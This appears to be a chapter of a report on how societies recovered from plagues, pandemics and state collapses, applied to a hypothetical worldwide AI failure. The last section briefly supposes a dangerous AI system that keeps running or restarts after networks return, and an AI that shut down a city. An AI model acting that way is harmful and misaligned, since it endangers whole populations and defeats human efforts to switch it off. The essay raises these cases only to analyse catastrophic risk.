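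Many survivors ended up richer, though not immediately. According to a survey by the same three economists, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022), English real wages (wages adjusted for prices) fell by about 20 per cent in the first two years, as crops went unharvested and prices soared. Wages then rose until the mid-fifteenth century, because fewer workers shared the same land. English income per person rose less than wages did, and in Spain it fell, probably because markets had shrunk and trade had become more expensive. The wage records mostly cover building workers and labourers on large farms, and they do not show how many days a year people worked.

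Income per person can make a disaster look like progress because the average includes only survivors. If 40 per cent of a population dies and the survivors' average income rises by 20 per cent, total output still falls by 28 per cent.

By the definition used here, the Black Death did not cause a societal collapse, because governments kept working. In 1349, while people were still dying, England issued a law limiting wages that held them down for most of the following decade. But people blamed Jews for the plague and killed or expelled about half of the Jewish communities in at least 363 European cities. Within the Holy Roman Empire, the violence was worse where bishops or the cities themselves ruled than where the emperor or a major prince did. Cities that attacked their Jewish residents grew about 30 per cent more slowly per century than cities that protected them.

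### Influenza and COVID-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1 per cent of the world's population, according to *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020). In the paper's data, the death rate was 5.2 per cent in India and 0.3 per cent in Australia, which had imposed a quarantine early. Other estimates of the global death toll run from about 17 million to 100 million.

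They used such differences between countries, together with each country's combat deaths, to separate the effects of influenza from those of the First World War. Each additional 1 per cent of the population that died of influenza was associated with a fall of about 3 per cent in output per person. At the worldwide death rate, this implies a fall of about 6 per cent in output per person in a typical country, and about 8 per cent in consumption. The data are compatible with both a full recovery within eight years and no recovery at all. The evidence is clearer for the war, after which about half of the lost output seems to have been permanent.

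COVID-19 was much less deadly. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021. In 2023 it was still roughly 3 per cent below the International Monetary Fund's pre-pandemic forecast, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains part of that gap.

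Life expectancy also rebounded. The United Nations estimates that it fell worldwide from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 and reached 73.3 in 2024. In the United States it fell from 78.8 to 76.4 and then rose to a record 79.0 in 2024. But statisticians calculate life expectancy from a single year's death rates, so it returns to normal as soon as death rates do, no matter how many people died in earlier years.

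Learning has recovered more slowly. In the rich countries of the OECD, 15-year-olds scored 15 points lower in mathematics in 2022 than in 2018, equivalent to about three quarters of a year of learning. In the American national tests of 2024, years after schools had reopened, 13- and 14-year-olds still scored 8 points lower in mathematics than that age group had in 2019, and reading scores had fallen further since 2022. A service can therefore be fully restored while the people who went without it are still behind, and many of these pupils will be working into the 2070s.

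Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?*, studied the aftermath of 19 pandemics since the fourteenth century that each killed at least 100,000 people. They estimated the effect on Europe's natural rate of interest, the rate at which saving and investment balance while prices stay stable. Twenty years after a pandemic, it was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. After wars, interest rates rose instead. British real wages were about 10 per cent higher 40 years after a pandemic, although that estimate is uncertain.

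Jordà and colleagues' explanation is that wars destroy buildings and machines, so investment becomes more valuable, while pandemics leave the survivors with more equipment than they need and make workers scarce. They recorded only whether each pandemic happened, because death tolls for the older ones are so uncertain. A local plague in Seville therefore counts as much as the Black Death. They expected a weaker effect after COVID-19, because it mainly killed people who had already retired and because governments borrowed heavily.

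These results help us judge recovery from an epidemic that somebody starts with AI's help. They are of little use for judging recovery from an AI failure that leaves workers and machines in place but makes it impossible to coordinate them.

### Three fallen states

The loss of organisation is easier to study in places where a government disappeared. Historians disagree about many of the ancient dates and population figures, so the recovery times for the two older cases are rough estimates.

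| Case | What fell | Area | What continued | Recovery by one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BC | The Mycenaean palaces, the Hittite Empire, trading cities such as Ugarit | Greece, Anatolia and the Syrian coast | Egypt and Assyria in weaker form, Phoenician cities, farming villages | Writing returned to mainland Greece after about 400 years |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century AD | Imperial government, its army and taxes, much long-distance trade | From Britain to North Africa | The eastern empire, the Church, Latin, parts of Roman law | The city of Rome regained its ancient peak of perhaps a million people in the 1930s |
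| Soviet Union, 1991 | The union's government and its planned economy | Fifteen new states with about 290 million people | Most ministries, schools, railways and power stations | Russia's output regained its 1990 level around 2007 |

How long Rome took to recover depends heavily on the measure used. The ancient city lived on grain the empire brought from Africa, so its size depended on the empire's power rather than on how well most people lived. Another measure is the lead in Greenland's ice, which came largely from smelting silver ore. Lead levels fell in the second century, about 300 years before the last western emperor lost his throne, and took more than 500 years to return to their earlier level. Dating the recovery from the emperor's fall would miss the earlier part of the decline.

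Greece lost writing because so few people used it. Palace scribes kept accounts in a script called Linear B, and when the palaces burned, nobody needed the accounts or trained new scribes. Ordinary Greeks went on farming and speaking Greek. They later adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived.

Russia in the 1990s is the closest match to an AI failure that damages organisation, because its output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998 even though most of its people and factories were still there. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer argued in *Disorganization* (1997) that supply chains had broken down. Under central planning, a factory had to buy from particular suppliers, and once the plan was gone, any of them could sell elsewhere or stop producing. If each supplier delivers 95 per cent of the time, a product that needs three suppliers gets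 made 86 per cent of the time, but one that needs twenty gets made only 36 per cent. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell furthest in industries with the most complex production.

Part of the fall in Russian output was less harmful than it sounds, since Soviet factories had made many things that nobody wanted. But health suffered. Men's life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, and overall life expectancy did not regain its 1990 level until about 2011. Power stations and schools mostly kept running, so the state and its economic system ended without a full societal collapse in most of the country.

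Russia also recovered while the rest of the world was working normally. It could import food and borrow money, and rising oil prices after 1999 paid for much of its growth. Its neighbours' recoveries varied widely. Poland, which gave up central planning at about the same time, had regained its earlier output by the mid-1990s, while Ukraine still had not when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

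### Why societies collapse, and who loses

Roman notes in *Theories and Models* that scholars have explained collapse in many ways. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually people pay high taxes just to keep what they already have, with nothing in reserve for the next invasion or drought. In Tainter's account, third-century Roman emperors paid for their armies by putting less and less silver in the coins, and later emperors taxed farmers so heavily that some abandoned their land. Collapse can then be a sensible way for people to escape costs that no longer benefit them.

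Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. In his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection edited by Miguel Centeno and others, he attributes fragility to hierarchies that extract wealth from the people below them. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he argues that as rulers take more, they fight each other over the wealth, and ordinary people have less reason to defend the state. He thinks many people were better off after such states fell. One piece of evidence is that skeletons from parts of Europe are taller after the Roman period than during it.

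Taller skeletons are weak evidence that collapse was good for people. If many had died, each survivor would have had more land and food, as happened after the Black Death. Height also doesn't measure how frightening or violent the change was. But Tainter and Kemp are probably right that rulers and city-dwellers lost more than farmers who could feed themselves.

That difference has largely disappeared in rich countries, where only a few per cent of workers farm, and those who do rely on diesel, fertiliser and spare parts. For people in high-rise flats, no longer paying tax would do little to make up for losing running water. Kemp accepts that a modern collapse would be far worse for ordinary people than most ancient ones were.

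Both theories are hard to test, because almost every fallen state had expensive officials and rich rulers, but so did many states that lasted for centuries. Neither theory specifies a level of cost or inequality at which collapse becomes likely.

Tainter also argues that collapse has become rarer because a society can collapse completely only if no powerful neighbour is ready to step in. Today another country would take over a failing state or support it with loans, so he expects any future collapse to be global. This is too strong if it rules out a breakdown of services and order in one country, as happened in Somalia in the 1990s. But his argument is relevant to a worldwide AI failure, which would leave no neighbour able to step in.

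### Rebuilding after a worldwide collapse

Haydn Belfield, who also has a chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, examines how a collapse could affect humanity's long-term survival. Survivors might die out, fail to rebuild, or rebuild something worse, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny. The third possibility is easy to miss if we define recovery only as restoring output.

In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) interviewed Rodriguez about her series of articles on whether humanity would recover. Rodriguez, a researcher, is fairly optimistic about survival. She points out that catastrophes usually hit some regions much less than others, and she thinks as few as 300 survivors could eventually restore the world's population. 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, describes two routes to extinction. Nearly everyone might die and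 the rest soon after, or the survivors might live on without recovering until a later disaster killed them.

The human population could recover, but only slowly. If 99.99 per cent of eight billion people died, 800,000 would be left. If they grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach eight billion again after about 930 years, while a group of 300 would need about 1,700. Before industrialisation, the world's population typically grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year, and at that rate the 800,000 would need more than 9,000 years.

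Rebuilding industry is less certain. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that survivors could do it again. The Industrial Revolution began only once, so we can't tell from history how likely a second one would be. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concludes that people could industrialise again but might take much longer. The coal and oil that are easiest to reach would already be used up, and survivors would have to relearn many skills. But they could salvage metal from ruined cities, and knowing that engines and vaccines are possible would save them a lot of searching.

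Rodriguez's article is now labeled outdated, and she calls her work on extinction a first step. The article still gives a reason to think that Q, the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after a catastrophe, could be high. But Q could be high even if recovery took centuries of poverty.

### What past recoveries leave out

The whole world has never collapsed at once, so history has no example of recovery from a global collapse. When Rome's western empire fell, China and Persia had their own governments, and people in the Americas were unaffected. Recovery often depended on places that had not collapsed. The Greeks got their alphabet from Phoenicia, and medieval western Europe got much of ancient Greek science back from Constantinople and the Islamic world.

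The Inughuit, a group of a few hundred people living in isolation in north-west Greenland, show what can happen without such contact. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members, and the survivors no longer knew how to make the kayaks and bows they needed for hunting. They went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich use this case in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) to show how much people depend on what others teach them. A country of several million people is much less likely to lose a skill than a group of a few hundred.

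The records are also incomplete. Officials and priests wrote most of the surviving texts, and a period can look dark partly because people stopped writing. Archaeologists can often date a city's burning only to within a few decades, so a century of separate troubles may look like one disaster.

The cases people study are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 societies collapse, 50 never recover, and those 50 leave no records. Historians would count 50 recoveries out of 50. The real bias is smaller, because archaeologists do find places that people abandoned for good, such as the Norse settlements in Greenland. For a global collapse, however, the bias would be complete, because nobody would be here to study it if humanity had failed to recover.

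### What AI would change

After 1352, the plague came back repeatedly for about two and a half centuries, and in many parts of Europe the population kept shrinking until about 1450. If a dangerous AI system were still running somewhere, or could restart when the networks did, recovery might look more like Europe's than like that of Japan's bombed cities, which nobody attacked again. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a year during rebuilding and each new attack destroys 20 per cent of it. With an attack every 15 years, output still rises by about 8 per cent from one attack to the next, after counting the damage. With an attack every 10 years, it falls by 2 to 3 per cent each time and never recovers.

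Lost skills could delay recovery even in a country whose AI had been switched off for good. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that specialisation made the Roman collapse worse. People in Roman Britain had bought good pottery from distant workshops. When the trade stopped, they could not make it themselves, and for a long time their pots were cruder than those made before the Romans came. An electricity company that had left its switching to AI for 20 years might similarly lack staff who could do it. Russia's engineers, by contrast, still knew how to run their power stations in 1992.

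Imported technology is another weak point. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build from parts made in many countries. Blanchard and Kremer's reasoning applies fully to such a product, so a broken chip industry might take decades to rebuild. But a water pump needs only electricity and a switch. A country willing to return to 1970s technology could restore many essential services long before it could make a modern computer, provided somebody had kept the drawings and could still build the parts.

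A worldwide failure might also leave no unharmed region to send help or teach lost skills. The places that used AI least would suffer least at first. More than two billion people do not use the internet, and about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming. But most of these people live in poor countries, which have few spare transformers or engineers to send, and many of these countries import fuel and fertiliser. They would be better able to keep people alive than to rebuild another country's power grid.

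Knowledge would be much harder to lose than it was in Mycenaean Greece. Most adults can now read, and libraries around the world hold printed books on medicine, farming and engineering. The instructions for a particular city's equipment would be easier to lose, since they may exist only on the supplier's servers. Hard drives also wear out, so files that survived the collapse could be unreadable a few decades later.

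Unlike any earlier cause of collapse, AI might also speed up recovery. Some models run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, and a mechanic could use one to learn how an unfamiliar pump works. How much this would help is uncertain. The models' advice in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was often wrong, and even with newer models, a repair crew with no expert to ask would find it hard to tell good advice from bad. The crew might also refuse to use a model at all if a similar one had just shut down their city.
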